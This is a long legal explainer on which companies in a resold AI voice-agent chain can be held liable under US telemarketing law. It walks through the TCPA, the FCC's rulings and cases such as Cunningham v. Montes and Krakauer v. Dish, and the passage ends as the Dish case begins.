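# Who is responsible when a resold AI voice agent breaks the law

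## The companies behind an AI phone call and the laws that reach them

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken phone conversation and can act on it, for example by booking an appointment. Businesses use voice agents to answer customers' calls and to call potential customers. Most of these businesses did not build the software. A roofing firm might buy it from a marketing agency, which rents it from a software company, which pays a developer such as OpenAI or Google for the AI model that composes the words. If the agent calls someone who never agreed to hear from it, several companies are involved in the call, and the person who answered may know the name of only one.

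The US law on which of these companies is responsible for the call consists mainly of two measures that are much older than the software. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) lets people sue over unwanted automated calls, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR). Courts and regulators have spent about three decades applying them to autodialers, recorded messages, sellers of contact details and hired call centers. Those cases involved cruder technology but a similar commercial arrangement, in which one company wants customers and a chain of others finds and calls them.

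### From the web form to the phone

Suppose a homeowner fills in an online form for roofing quotes. The form belongs to a lead generator, a company that collects and sells people's contact details, often along with their consent to be called. Small print near the button says the homeowner agrees to calls from the site's partners. The details may then pass between companies more than once. In one suit against the insurer Liberty Mutual, an aggregator called All Web Leads supplied the plaintiff's details and another company, Jornaya, tracked the consent wording for the insurer, according to Insurance Business' *Liberty Mutual hit with class action over robocall consent practices*. The complaint alleges that Liberty Mutual reviewed and approved that wording in advance.

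The roofing firm is the end business, the company whose goods or services the call promotes. Telemarketing law calls it the seller. It bought its voice agent from a reseller, a company that sells access to a platform it does not own. The reseller loads the purchased phone numbers and writes the prompt, the standing instructions that give the agent a name, an offer to make and rules for when to pass the call to a human. The product is often white-label, meaning the reseller sells it under its own brand and hides the platform's name, so the roofing firm may not know whose software makes its calls.

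The platform combines models, phone lines and controls into a voice agent that others can configure. At the scheduled time, its software sends the call to a phone company, the originating carrier, which puts it onto the public network. Each time the homeowner speaks, a speech-recognition model turns the words into text, a language model uses that text and the prompt to write a reply, and a voice model reads the reply aloud, usually within a second or so. (Some newer models take in speech and produce speech directly.) The companies that own these models are the model providers, and the words and the voice may come from different providers. If the homeowner agrees to a visit, the agent adds it to the roofing firm's calendar. The homeowner hears only the company name that the reseller put in the prompt.

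Contracts differ, but sight and control usually fall out roughly like this:

| Company | Supplies | Usually sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead generator | Number list, record of consent | The form and when someone submitted it | The form's wording, which numbers it sells |
| End business | Brand, offer | Bookings, transferred calls, whatever reports the reseller shares | The offer, the source of leads, whether the campaign runs at all |
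| Reseller | Prompt, setup | Transcripts and recordings for its own clients | Prompt, calling hours, the suppression list (numbers that nobody may call) |
| Platform | Software that runs the call | Logs and volumes across all its customers | Default settings, calling limits, a customer's access |
| Model provider | Words or voice | Text or audio passing through the model | The model, its usage rules, the platform's access |
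| Originating carrier | Phone line | Numbers, times and lengths of calls | Whether it accepts the traffic |

The evidence is split between companies. The lead generator knows what the homeowner agreed to but never hears the call. The model provider processes every word of the call, ordinarily without knowing whether the homeowner consented to anything. The reseller is best placed to compare the consent with the call, but it is often the smallest company in the chain.

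### A chain in court

A November 2026 suit shows how much of such a chain a lawsuit can reveal. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) describes the case, *Baus v. Allstate Insurance Company*, based on the complaint. A man in Woodinville, Washington, sued three companies in federal court: Allstate, the insurer; the Hardin Agency, a local agency that sells Allstate policies; and Navlan PR LLC, a lead vendor that, according to the complaint, does business as both InboundCD and Consumer Insurance Association.

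The plaintiff alleges that he received a series of calls to his home phone between November 9 and November 16, 2022, each offering to save him up to $450 on car insurance. On the first call, a voice introduced itself as "Lisa with Consumer Insurance Association" and named Allstate as one of the providers it worked with. An employee of the Hardin Agency called him the same day about a quote. He says he told the agency that the earlier call was a prerecorded AI call and asked it not to call again, but he then received three more calls. The agency later identified InboundCD as its lead vendor.

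So the brand on the call belonged to neither the insurer nor the agency, and the end business became clear only when a human took over the sale. No model provider, platform or carrier is a defendant. In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, however, a Virginia consumer sought to hold OpenAI directly liable for marketing texts sent through a company called Fresh Start Group, using numbers from the phone-services company Twilio, according to the National Law Review's description of the complaint. But that complaint concerned texts, and plaintiffs more often sue a company whose product the caller was selling.

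*Baus* rests on disputed allegations. A lawyer for InboundCD acknowledged that the company had called the plaintiff but denied that it used a prerecorded or artificial voice. The plaintiff infers that "Lisa" was a machine from unnatural pauses, phrases that did not fit and questions repeated in identical form. The calls also date from 2022, before voice agents built on large language models were in common use, so "Lisa", if it was a machine, was probably simpler than what a reseller offers today. The case is therefore more useful for understanding the companies involved than the technology.

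Chains can be longer than this one. TCPAWorld (2024), a telemarketing-law blog written from the defense side, describes the chain in *Hossfeld v. Allstate*. Two Allstate agents in Texas each hired a company called Transfer Kings to bring in business. Transfer Kings hired Atlantic Telemarketing without telling the agents. Atlantic bought leads from Policy Genius, called the plaintiff based on a web form that he denied filling in, and passed the call back up the chain to the agents. The trial court held Allstate liable, but the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed on June 24, 2026 because the plaintiff had not established Allstate's liability for a subcontractor's calls, according to *Unanimous Seventh Circuit Panel Limits TCPA Liability For Downstream Telemarketers* (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026).

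### What the two laws forbid

One of the two relevant parts of the TCPA restricts how calls are made. It forbids calling a home line with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the called person gave prior express consent or an exemption applies. Without that consent, it also forbids calling a cell phone with either such a voice or an autodialer. A single illegal call is enough for a lawsuit.

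The other part protects people who have said they do not want sales calls, through the National Do Not Call Registry and the internal lists that companies must keep. It applies whether a human or a machine is talking. To sue, a person must have received more than one call within 12 months "by or on behalf of the same entity", a condition quoted in Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026). That wording also covers calls that a company did not place itself, and much of the litigation over hired callers is about how far it reaches.

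Under the voice rule, a plaintiff can recover $500 per call without proving any loss, and a court can raise that to $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing. There is no overall cap, as the voice platform Retell AI warns its customers in *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound*. A reseller that loads a bad list of 20,000 numbers and lets the agent call each one once creates a possible liability of $10 million, or $30 million if the violation was willful or knowing. This is why plaintiffs' lawyers bring these cases as class actions, and why it matters so much which company in the chain has money.

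State attorneys general can also sue under the TCPA. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the statute, can impose fines.

The TSR is narrower than the TCPA in that it covers only telemarketing, so a pharmacy's reminder or a pollster's call generally falls outside it. It forbids misleading claims, calls to numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry, and recorded sales messages sent without the recipient's written agreement. It is wider in that it also reaches companies that make no calls themselves, if they give a violator substantial assistance while knowing of the violation or deliberately avoiding knowledge of it. The FTC and the states bring nearly all enforcement actions. A private person can sue only over actual damages of more than $50,000, which an unwanted call almost never causes. People who sue over a voice agent's unwanted calls will therefore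 use the TCPA, but platforms and carriers also face possible action by the FTC.

### Why rules for recordings cover AI voices

Congress wrote the TCPA with recorded messages in mind, but a voice agent composes each sentence during the call, in response to what the other person has just said. A company selling such agents could argue that this makes them more like human salespeople than recordings.

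The FCC rejected that argument in a February 2024 declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). A declaratory ruling is a formal statement of how the agency reads existing law. The statute defines neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded", but it joins them with "or", so a voice needs to be only one of the two. The FCC reasoned that AI voices are artificial because no person is speaking. It drew on its 2020 ruling that soundboard calls, in which a live operator listens and picks recorded clips to play in reply, fall under the statute despite the operator's presence. Software that chooses the lines seems to have no stronger case for an exemption than a human who does. The 2024 ruling also allows no exception for technology that claims to offer the equivalent of a live agent. Nobody who commented on the question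 opposed the conclusion.

Anyone who places such calls has three duties. The caller needs prior consent, which must be in writing if the call is telemarketing. The message must begin by identifying the business responsible for the call, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out. The voice rule does not apply when a customer calls a business and a voice agent answers, but wiretap law may. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) counts voice agents among the products that plaintiffs are now suing over.

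The ruling matters more because the Supreme Court had already narrowed the statute's other trigger. Before 2021, many TCPA suits depended on showing that the defendant had used an autodialer, and some courts counted any system that dialed automatically from a stored list. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Court held that an autodialer must be able to store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator. Hardly any modern sales operations work that way, because they call people who filled in a form. After the decision, a company with human agents could dial a purchased list as fast as it liked without triggering the autodialer rule.

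If that company replaces its human agents with voice agents but keeps the same list and dialing software, the statute applies to it again, because the artificial voice alone is enough. TCPAWorld's *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (2026) discusses a ruling in which the court said that, for a home line, the plaintiff must plead a call to a residential number, an artificial or prerecorded voice delivering a message, and the absence of consent. The defendant had argued that its power dialer was not an autodialer, but none of those elements depends on the type of dialer.

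The voice rule has a limit, at least in the western states. On January 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that the rule applies only when a call begins with a prerecorded message (Backman and Taub, 2026, *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*). The court understood Congress to be concerned with the nuisance of picking up the phone and hearing a robot. An AI agent that opens the call fits that description, but a business that has a human open the call and then brings in the agent could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

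The FCC's ruling also carries less weight in court than when it was issued. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over fax advertising, the Supreme Court held 6–3 on June 20, 2025 that district courts need not follow an agency's reading of a statute in suits under it. Judges must interpret the statute themselves, in the words of SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, "while affording appropriate respect to the agency's interpretation", and they have since done so. For decades, courts had relied largely on the FCC in assuming that a text message was a "telephone call" under the do-not-call provision. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that it is not, which the law firm Foley (2026) identifies as the first such decision by a federal appeals court.

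A defendant can therefore raise the live-agent argument again before a district judge. It is unlikely to succeed, because the statute itself uses the word "artificial", and a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. The Ninth Circuit also wrote in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), before the FCC's ruling on AI voices, that the term includes a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence". That remark isn't binding, since the case was about text messages, but it didn't rely on the FCC's view. *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), from the blog TCPAWorld, likewise concludes that callers still need consent, even though the blog's readers would have preferred the opposite answer. The requirement that consent to sales calls be in writing looks more open to challenge, because it comes from the FCC's rules and not from the statute.

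### How often people sue

TCPA class actions nearly doubled from 915 in the first ten months of 2024 to 1,807 in the same months of 2025, according to figures from WebRecon, a firm that counts consumer litigation, reported in TCPAWorld's *TCPA AVALANCHE* (2025). Filings reached a monthly record of 255 in April 2026, according to TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026). They then fell sharply to 108 in July 2026, compared with 198 in July 2025. Even so, the total for January to July 2026 was 1,371, about 10% above the 1,250 in the same months of 2025. TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026) suggests several possible reasons for the drop, including confusion over whether the do-not-call rules cover texts, but does not settle on one.

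These totals include every kind of TCPA claim, so they don't show how many suits concern AI voices. CompliancePoint, which sells compliance services, reports in *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026) that people who had filed at least two TCPA cases accounted for 54% of all TCPA cases in 2025. A company that calls the wrong number therefore has a fair chance of reaching someone who knows how to document the call for a lawsuit.

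In most of the AI-voice suits of 2026, a consumer hears something odd in the voice and sues the company whose product it was selling. Levine reports that *Fennessy v. The Allstate Corporation*, which reached an Illinois federal court eight days after *Baus*, concerns calls in July 2026 that included a voicemail from "Eliza with Allstate". *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice* (Richards, 2026) describes another November case, in which the plaintiff alleges that Credit One Bank used a recording or an AI voice and kept calling after people asked it to stop.

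The complaint against Mortgage One Funding, a Michigan lender, gives more detail. MPA's *Artificial voice cold calls spark class action against mortgage lender* describes a January 2026 call to a Pennsylvania consumer whose number had been on the national registry since 2023. A voice with awkward pauses and odd inflection said it was from "the Mortgage One Funding rate team" and claimed to be returning an earlier call, which the consumer denies making. It then transferred the consumer to a live person who said he was with the lender. The plaintiff sued in February, before the lender had given its side, and could not tell whose software had made the call. The complaint therefore alleges that Mortgage One placed the calls either directly or through third parties acting on its behalf, and the law applies a different test to each.

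## Deciding who made the call

The allegation that Mortgage One placed the calls itself is a claim of direct liability, which depends on who made the call. The TCPA's voice rule uses "make" for calls to cell phones and "initiate" for calls to home lines, and Congress defined neither word. The missing definitions mattered little when a company owned its phones and employed the people who used them, but it is not obvious who makes a voice agent's call. The roofing firm wants the call, the reseller schedules it, the platform's software dials, and a model generates every sentence.

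### Placing the call

The FCC defined "initiate" in its *Declaratory Ruling* (2013), after two courts asked it for guidance in lawsuits over the satellite-television company Dish Network, whose independent dealers had allegedly sold subscriptions through illegal calls. Under the ruling, a company initiates a call when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call". Having "some role, however minor, in the causal chain" is generally not enough. Several states had argued that Dish initiated the dealers' calls because nobody would have made them if Dish hadn't been paying. The FCC thought this too broad, because a manufacturer would then initiate every call in which a retailer tried to sell its product.

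As an exception, the ruling said a seller could be so involved in placing a specific call that it is directly liable even though someone else dials. The FCC's example was a seller who gives "specific and comprehensive instructions as to timing and the manner of the call". Few clients of a human call center would give such detailed instructions, but a voice agent's prompt is itself a detailed set of instructions. A roofing firm that wrote the prompt and set the calling schedule might therefore fit the example, even if the reseller started the calls. That reading stretches an example from 2013, and a firm that only approved the reseller's wording would fit it much less well.

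In the disputes described below, regulators and judges mostly looked for the person who launched the calls. Taken literally, the word "physically" would make the platform the caller every time, because its computers do the dialing. But a dialing service that ran only when a customer pressed start was not treated as the caller just because it did the dialing.

### The 2015 factors

Two years later the FCC turned to apps and calling platforms, in an order that answered 21 petitions from businesses and others. It asked two questions about each call, which a federal court later applied in *Hurley v. Messer* (2018): who took the steps needed to place it physically, and whether anyone else was involved so closely that the law should treat them as having initiated it too. The second question depends on all the circumstances. *Cunningham v. Montes* (2019), a ruling by a federal trial court in Wisconsin,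 breaks the FCC's discussion into seven factors:

- how far the company controls what the call says
- how far it controls when the call goes out
- how far it controls who receives the call
- whether its service only reacts, placing calls as the customer has arranged them
- whether it willfully lets customers display a false number for fraudulent purposes (spoofing)
- whether it helps telemarketers block caller ID
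- whether it has knowingly let customers use its platform unlawfully

The list is open-ended and doesn't weight the factors. The best guide to how much each one matters is how the FCC treated three apps in the same order, including YouMail and Glide. YouMail let people set up automatic text replies to callers who left them a voicemail, and the FCC found that the app did not make or initiate those texts. Glide sent invitations to the people in a user's contact list, and the FCC found that the app did make or initiate those messages, according to Perkins Coie's *The July 2015 TCPA Omnibus Declaratory Ruling and Order*. Glide's users had played no real part in deciding whether to send the invitations or who would get them.

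TextMe is the most instructive of the three because it wrote the message but was not the caller. It also sent invitations, but each user chose whether to invite all, some or none of their friends. Klein Moynihan Turco's *FCC Exempts Certain App Providers from TCPA Initiator Regulation* recounts that the FCC called TextMe's control of the wording "a reason for concern" but did not treat the app as the initiator. So choosing the recipients and setting the messages in motion seems to count for more than writing the words. This helps model providers, whose software writes nearly everything a voice agent says but ordinarily has no part in choosing whom it calls.

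In 2009, a text-message platform called Club Texting asked the FCC to apply the more lenient test it uses for junk faxes. Under that test, a company that sends faxes for others is liable only if it was highly involved in the unlawful activity, or had actual notice of it, and failed to take steps to prevent it. An FCC bureau refused the request in January 2016 and said that the 2015 factors applied instead, according to *FCC Reaffirms Potential TCPA Liability for Text Message Platforms* (2016).

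### Vendors that helped run the calls

Dialing Services sold a web-based robocalling service. Customers paid per call, chose the numbers, and either uploaded a recording or made one on the company's platform. The FCC's staff found that the service was responsible for more than 4.7 million robocalls to cell phones in three months, all without consent, and issued a formal warning. They then found 184 more unauthorized calls from May 2013, according to Inside Privacy's *FCC Fines Calling Platform $2.88 Million for TCPA Violations*. The FCC proposed a fine of $2.94 million in 2014 and imposed one of $2.88 million in 2017.

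The company argued that its customers made the calls, and that it generally neither chose the numbers nor had any way to know who had consented. JD Supra's *FCC Proposes Nearly $3M TCPA Fine* sets out what the FCC, in its 2014 response, listed the company as having done. The company had provided the software and secured the phone connections. Its software detected whether a person or a voicemail system had answered, then delivered or withheld the message as the customer preferred. The company had sometimes given customers technical help and made voter lists available to them.

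Any voice-agent platform does most of what is on that list, so if those acts were enough, nearly every platform would be a caller. By the time of the fine, the emphasis had moved. In a 2017 statement on the case, Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, pointed to a featured service that hid or falsified the calling number. He thought it "even more significant" that the company helped customers craft and structure their messages to conceal their true intentions. The warning also affected the size of the fine. The FCC reduced the fine because four of the 184 calls had not been violations, and $2.88 million is exactly $16,000 for each of the other 180. The millions of calls before the warning apparently added nothing to the fine.

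According to Kelley Drye's *Enforcement Action in Focus*, this was the first time the FCC held a company liable for enabling other people's robocalls when the company neither created the messages directly nor directed who would receive them. Next TV's *FCC Fines Robocaller $2.88 Million* reports that Commissioner Michael O'Rielly dissented, objecting that the FCC was punishing a technology and its operator rather than the companies directly behind the calls.

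The defendant in *Cunningham* looks even more like a voice-agent reseller. Michael Montes was the only person working at TollFreeZone.com, which sold access to an autodialer owned by Technologic, a Panamanian company. Customers agreed to terms of use that required them to obey the TCPA, then uploaded a recording and a list of numbers and launched their own campaigns. Craig Cunningham sued Montes and his companies, but not Technologic, over calls from several of these customers. Nobody disputed that the calls were illegal.

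Cunningham said four facts made Montes the caller. The judge gave no weight to three of them: Montes had set up accounts, he had recorded training videos and answered perhaps a dozen support calls a day, and his customers could not have called so many people without him or some other provider. These facts showed only that he ran a calling platform and taught people to use it, and such a platform has lawful uses. About 70% of his customers were political, and the judge noted that political calls to landlines do not violate the statute.

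The fourth fact decided the point. For some customers Montes did "all the legwork", loading the numbers and the recording and then pressing start. He sometimes helped write the script too. He maintained that he had done this only for political customers, but answered "I might have" when a lawyer asked whether he had ever written a script for a commercial one.

The judge found that Montes could also be liable because of what he knew. The judge took his terms of use, which Montes believed absolved him, as evidence that he knew customers might break the TCPA, because the terms made them promise to obey it. Montes had also blocked calls to four states after regulators acted against such calls in two of them, a court in the third entered a judgment against him, and he learned that Cunningham, in the fourth, was likely to sue. He did nothing to check that customers complied anywhere else. The judge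 thought a jury could infer that Montes knew the campaigns were illegal and was helping customers avoid the consequences. The judge added that the blocking was itself a form of control over whom customers called.

That last step should worry a careful platform, because it turns a safeguard into evidence against the company that installed it. But Montes blocked only the places where someone had complained and allowed the same conduct everywhere else. A platform that screens every customer's list against the Do Not Call Registry also controls its traffic, but it would be much harder to infer that it was shielding lawbreakers.

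The judge denied Montes's request to end the case without a trial but did not find him liable, so a jury could still have believed him. But he would have had difficulty proving that he had stayed out of the commercial campaigns, because he had kept no records of them. The judge also allowed Cunningham to connect the calls to the platform with circumstantial evidence, including company names in a drop-down menu on its website.

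### Vendors that supplied one part

*Lucas v. Telemarketer Calling* concerned vendors less directly involved in placing the calls. Vincent Lucas, an Ohio man who represented himself, sued three related companies that he said sold phone numbers to telemarketers. They also offered a service that let telemarketers choose the caller name shown on the recipient's phone. Lucas alleged that local phone companies paid a fee each time they looked up one of those names, and that the vendors shared the fees with the telemarketers, who could therefore earn money even from unanswered calls. The plaintiff in *Spiegel v. EngageTel* (2019), an Illinois case, alleged a similar scheme to collect these fees, known in the trade as "dip fees".

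The vendors won at first. On May 29, 2019, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, affirmed the dismissal of *Lucas v. Telemarketer Calling From (407) 476-5680*. Lucas had claimed that one vendor placed two of the calls, but the evidence showed that the company Sale Technology had made them. The vendors were also not liable for calls the telemarketers made, because the telemarketers were not acting on the vendors' behalf or under their control.

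On November 1, 2019, the same three judges withdrew part of that decision. They said they had given "too much weight" to the 2013 ruling without adequately considering the 2015 factors and the Dialing Services fine. Lucas had alleged that the vendors knew their customers were making illegal calls with numbers the vendors sold them, and knowledge is one of the 2015 factors. In *TCPA Risks to Platform Providers Increase as Sixth Circuit Reverses Itself* (2019), TCPAWorld interpreted the order as a sign that a platform might be liable merely for knowingly allowing unlawful use.

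The appeals court's order was somewhat narrower, leaving the trial court to decide whether the later FCC decisions applied and, if so, whether Lucas had a valid claim under them. As the Ohio trial court pointed out, no court had answered either question by March 2020. In December 2020 that court ordered a default against the president of one of the vendors because he had failed to appear, so the default did not test the legal theory. The FCC might have resolved the matter. Lucas had asked it in 2014 whether a company is liable for knowingly giving a telemarketer substantial assistance, which is a ground for liability under the TSR. He was still waiting for an answer in March 2020, when the trial court wrote to ask the agency whether it was still considering his petition.

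Other courts have also distinguished companies by what they knew, at least when deciding whether a case may proceed. In *Hurley*, the plaintiff sued Callcentric and RingCentral, the internet phone companies that carried a robocall, and Fiverr, an online marketplace for services such as voice recordings. Manatt's *Court: Platform Providers, Software Company May Be Liable Under TCPA* explains that the judge allowed the claims against the phone companies to proceed because the plaintiff alleged that they had knowingly let a customer use their platforms for unlawful calls. Nothing suggested that Fiverr was involved in placing the call. The National Law Review compares this with a 2016 ruling that the politician Mike Huckabee was not liable merely because robocalls used his voice.

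Fiverr is probably a model provider's best precedent, because both supply a voice on request and leave someone else to decide whom to call. The analogy is imperfect because a marketplace's role ends once it sells a recording, whereas a voice model runs throughout every call and the provider can cut off a customer at any time. A provider that kept serving a customer after receiving a specific warning would look more like the phone companies than like Fiverr.

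### The claim to be only a conduit

Vendors in these cases usually say that they only carry what their customers send, while customers sometimes say that the vendor is the sender. In *Saunders v. Dyck-O'Neal*, the defendant's messages went out through VoApps, a platform that leaves voicemails without making the phone ring. The defendant argued that VoApps had sent them. A federal court in Michigan rejected the argument in February 2025 and held that the customer could be liable, according to TCPAWorld's *Not Minimal* (2025). A roofing firm or reseller that starts a campaign should therefore not expect to avoid liability because the platform's computers did the dialing. The two-part test also allows more than one party to count as having made the same call.

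Platforms often base their version of the argument on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section protects online services from suits that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Because of it, people could not sue the classified-ads site Craigslist under housing law over discriminatory ads its users had posted. Montes said he stood in the same position toward his customers' recordings.

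The judge in *Cunningham* found no case that had extended Section 230 to a telemarketing service, and he declined to extend it himself. He borrowed an analogy from *Nunes v. Twitter*, a 2016 case about unwanted texts. If a newspaper prints false gossip and the victim sues the delivery person, the suit treats the delivery person as a publisher. If the delivery person wakes a household by throwing the paper noisily at the door, a suit over the noise does not, because the complaint would be the same if the object were a rock. A TCPA claim is likewise about the disturbance. The judge also reasoned, more narrowly, that someone who controlled his customers' campaigns could not claim to be a neutral conduit in any event.

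One trial judge's view does not bind other courts, and a platform that only delivered its customers' recordings would have a better case than Montes had. A voice-agent platform would have a weaker case than Montes, because Section 230 covers information from another source, and a voice agent's sentences come from software that the platform itself selected and connected to the call. A customer's prompt shapes those sentences but does not supply most of them. Even a court that disagreed with the newspaper analogy would have to decide whose words the agent spoke before applying the protection.

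### Applying the factors to voice agents

The table gives the most likely answer for four common arrangements. It covers only direct liability, so a company that is not directly liable may still be liable for the actions of a caller it hired.

| Arrangement | Likely maker of the call | Closest precedent | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service tool: the customer writes the prompt, loads the list and starts the calls | The customer | Montes's routine support and training | Fairly settled, unless the platform knows of illegal use |
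| Reseller writes the prompt and uploads the list | The reseller, especially if it also starts the calls | The campaigns that Montes ran himself | Strong inference from a ruling that stopped short of liability |
| Platform supplies templates or leads | The customer if the platform supplies only templates; possibly both if it supplies the numbers | TextMe's wording; Dialing Services' voter lists | Inference, and weaker for leads |
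| Agent chooses whom to call and when | The company that set up the choice, which may be the platform | Glide's invitations | Inference from a case about text messages |

None of these precedents involved a voice agent, and the legal basis for them has changed. In 2019 the judge in *Cunningham* treated the FCC's 2015 order as binding, as did many other judges. A 2019 review by the National Consumer Law Center lists seven federal appeals courts that required judges to follow such orders. Since the Supreme Court's *McLaughlin* decision in 2025, a trial judge may interpret "make" and "initiate" independently, giving the FCC's view respect but not treating it as binding.

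Some judges were already reading those words narrowly. Manatt's *Texting Platform Company Defeats Summary Judgment in Texas* describes a 2019 case against the texting company Upland Software, in which a Texas magistrate judge observed that some courts apply the statute only to whoever makes or initiates the call, while others apply it more broadly. Within weeks, another ruling found that Twilio might be directly liable for its customers' texts, according to TCPAWorld's *Platform Providers* page.

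Of the seven factors, knowledge looks the most vulnerable to a fresh reading. In the ordinary sense of the word, someone who loads a list and presses start has made a call, but someone who only knows that a customer is making illegal calls has not, even if knowing is blameworthy. This matters most in the table's first row, where the platform's main legal risk comes from what it knows. A reseller has less to gain from a narrow reading because the case against it rests mostly on what it did.

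The reseller's row does depend on who did which task. Suppose an agency writes the prompt and uploads the numbers, then leaves the roofing firm to start the campaign from its own dashboard. The agency controlled the message and the recipients, while the firm controlled the timing and took the final physical step. Under the 2015 factors, both could be makers of the call. If the agency also chose the hours and pressed start, as agencies selling a managed service commonly do, its position is close to Montes's on the facts least favorable to him. The white-label brand does not change this, because the factors concern what a company did and knew.

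Offering templates is less risky for a platform than supplying phone numbers. A library of sample prompts for roofers resembles TextMe's standard invitation, provided the customer decides whether to use one and whom to call. A template that helps callers disguise a sales pitch would be closer to what Pai condemned. Supplying numbers is more serious because it bears on the factor that separated TextMe from Glide. But Dialing Services' voter lists were one of many factors, so it is unclear how much they counted. A lead generator that only sells numbers does not ordinarily make a call, but a platform that also dials them for the customer does.

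An agent that selects its own calls is the hardest case. The roofing firm might connect a voice agent to its customer database and tell it to fill next week's calendar. Each morning the agent would rank several thousand old contacts, pick forty, predict when each is likely to answer, and call them then. No human would have chosen the people or the times. The statute's prohibition applies to persons, and software is not a person, so a court would have to attribute the choice to a company.

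Glide suggests how a court might decide who made the call. If the ranking and scheduling are the platform's own feature and the customer only turns it on, the customer has about as much say over each call as Glide's users had over each invitation, and the platform starts to look like the maker. It could hardly claim that its service only reacts. If the reseller wrote the selection rules, for example by telling the agent to call everyone who requested a quote in the past two years, the reseller has in substance chosen whom the agent calls. The roofing firm's position is less certain. It supplied the database and the goal, which is more than Glide's users knowingly did, but wanting a full calendar is close to the kind of cause the FCC thought too remote in 2013.

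## Deciding when a business answers for callers it hired

Under vicarious liability, a roofing firm may have to pay for an illegal call that another company made on its behalf. Plaintiffs rely on this heavily because the name they hear is usually the end business's. *Lamb v. Mortgage One Funding* is a typical suit. Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026) reports that it was filed on February 24, 2026. The plaintiff did not have to know whether the lender or a hired telemarketer had placed the calls. In its 2013 ruling on Dish, the FCC said that consumers need not prove the relationship when they file. They can get the evidence later through discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

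The FCC decided that hiring companies can be answerable for illegal robocalls as well as do-not-call violations. Dish had argued that they were answerable only for do-not-call violations, because only that part of the TCPA mentions calls made "on behalf of" someone. But courts ordinarily assume that a federal statute of this kind includes the general law of agency, which governs when one person's acts count as another's, and the FCC saw no sign that Congress wanted an exception for robocalls. The FCC also reasoned that the company placing the calls may be broke, abroad or impossible to identify, while the seller can choose its telemarketers and watch what they do. Appeals courts have since adopted the same reading on their own authority, so it should survive the Supreme Court's *McLaughlin* decision.

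In this body of law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. In the cases that follow, the agent is a hired telemarketer or marketing firm, never software.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent or allowed it to do. The plaintiff has to prove that the two companies agreed that one would act for the other and under its control, and that the illegal calls fell within that work. The principal need not have explicitly told the agent to make illegal calls. According to Judge Wilkinson's 2019 appeal opinion in *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.*, the trial judge told the jury that authority could also come from acquiescence, if the principal had known of similar conduct before and had gone along with it. The usual evidence is the contract, later instructions, and internal messages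 about how the principal responded to complaints.

Apparent authority requires that the person who answered the phone reasonably believed the caller had authority to act for the principal, and that this belief trace back to something the principal did. A roofing firm is not liable merely because a stranger claims to represent it, but if the firm lets a marketing agency use its name, a homeowner could reasonably rely on that. Private limits on the agent's authority do not bind someone who could not have known of them. The FCC concluded that a contract clause forbidding illegal telemarketing would not by itself protect the seller.

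A principal ratifies a call after the fact by keeping its benefit, such as a new customer, while knowing how the agent got it or knowing enough that a reasonable person would have looked into it. The FCC's example was a seller who knows that a telemarketer is repeatedly breaking the law and fails to end the relationship, or even "promot[es] or celebrat[es]" the telemarketer. The caller must also have been acting, or claiming to act, as the principal's agent, a condition that has defeated at least one large class action.

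The same ruling lists evidence that could show apparent authority:

- the seller gives the caller detailed information about its products and prices, or about its customers
- the caller can enter customers' details into the seller's own systems
- the caller may use the seller's trade name and trademarks
- the seller wrote, reviewed or approved the sales script

The FCC added that a seller is responsible if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that an authorized telemarketer was breaking the law and did not take effective steps within its power to stop it. In the FCC's view, evidence of this kind should be enough to require the seller to prove that a reasonable consumer would not have taken the telemarketer for its agent.

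An ordinary white-label voice agent meets nearly every item on the list. The prompt contains the roofing firm's name and prices, the software writes appointments into the firm's calendar, and the firm approved the script if someone there read the prompt and said it looked fine.

But the list carries limited weight. When Dish challenged it, the federal appeals court in Washington held that it does not bind other courts, according to Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law*, though judges may still find it persuasive (National Law Review, 2022). In *Krakauer*, the dealer used Dish's name and typed orders into Dish's system, yet the trial judge rejected both apparent authority and ratification before trial. Dish was later made to pay in that case solely on the basis of actual authority.

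Judges reading the statute for themselves could also be harder on sellers than the FCC was. Ajit Pai, then a commissioner, dissented in part from the 2013 ruling. He thought "on behalf of" must add something to ordinary agency law, or Congress would not have written it. He concluded that a seller should answer for an authorized telemarketer's do-not-call violations even if the seller had no control over the telemarketer. The majority did not call this reading wrong, but said that the agency's existing rules supported the opposite one and that changing them would take a formal rulemaking. After *McLaughlin*, a trial judge could adopt Pai's reading without a rulemaking.

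### Dish and its dealer

Thomas Krakauer put his home number on the National Do Not Call Registry in 2003. In May 2009, a man calling himself Ken called to sell him Dish satellite television. Ken worked for Satellite Systems Network (SSN), one of a few dozen dealers that sold Dish by phone across the country and entered customers directly into Dish's ordering system.

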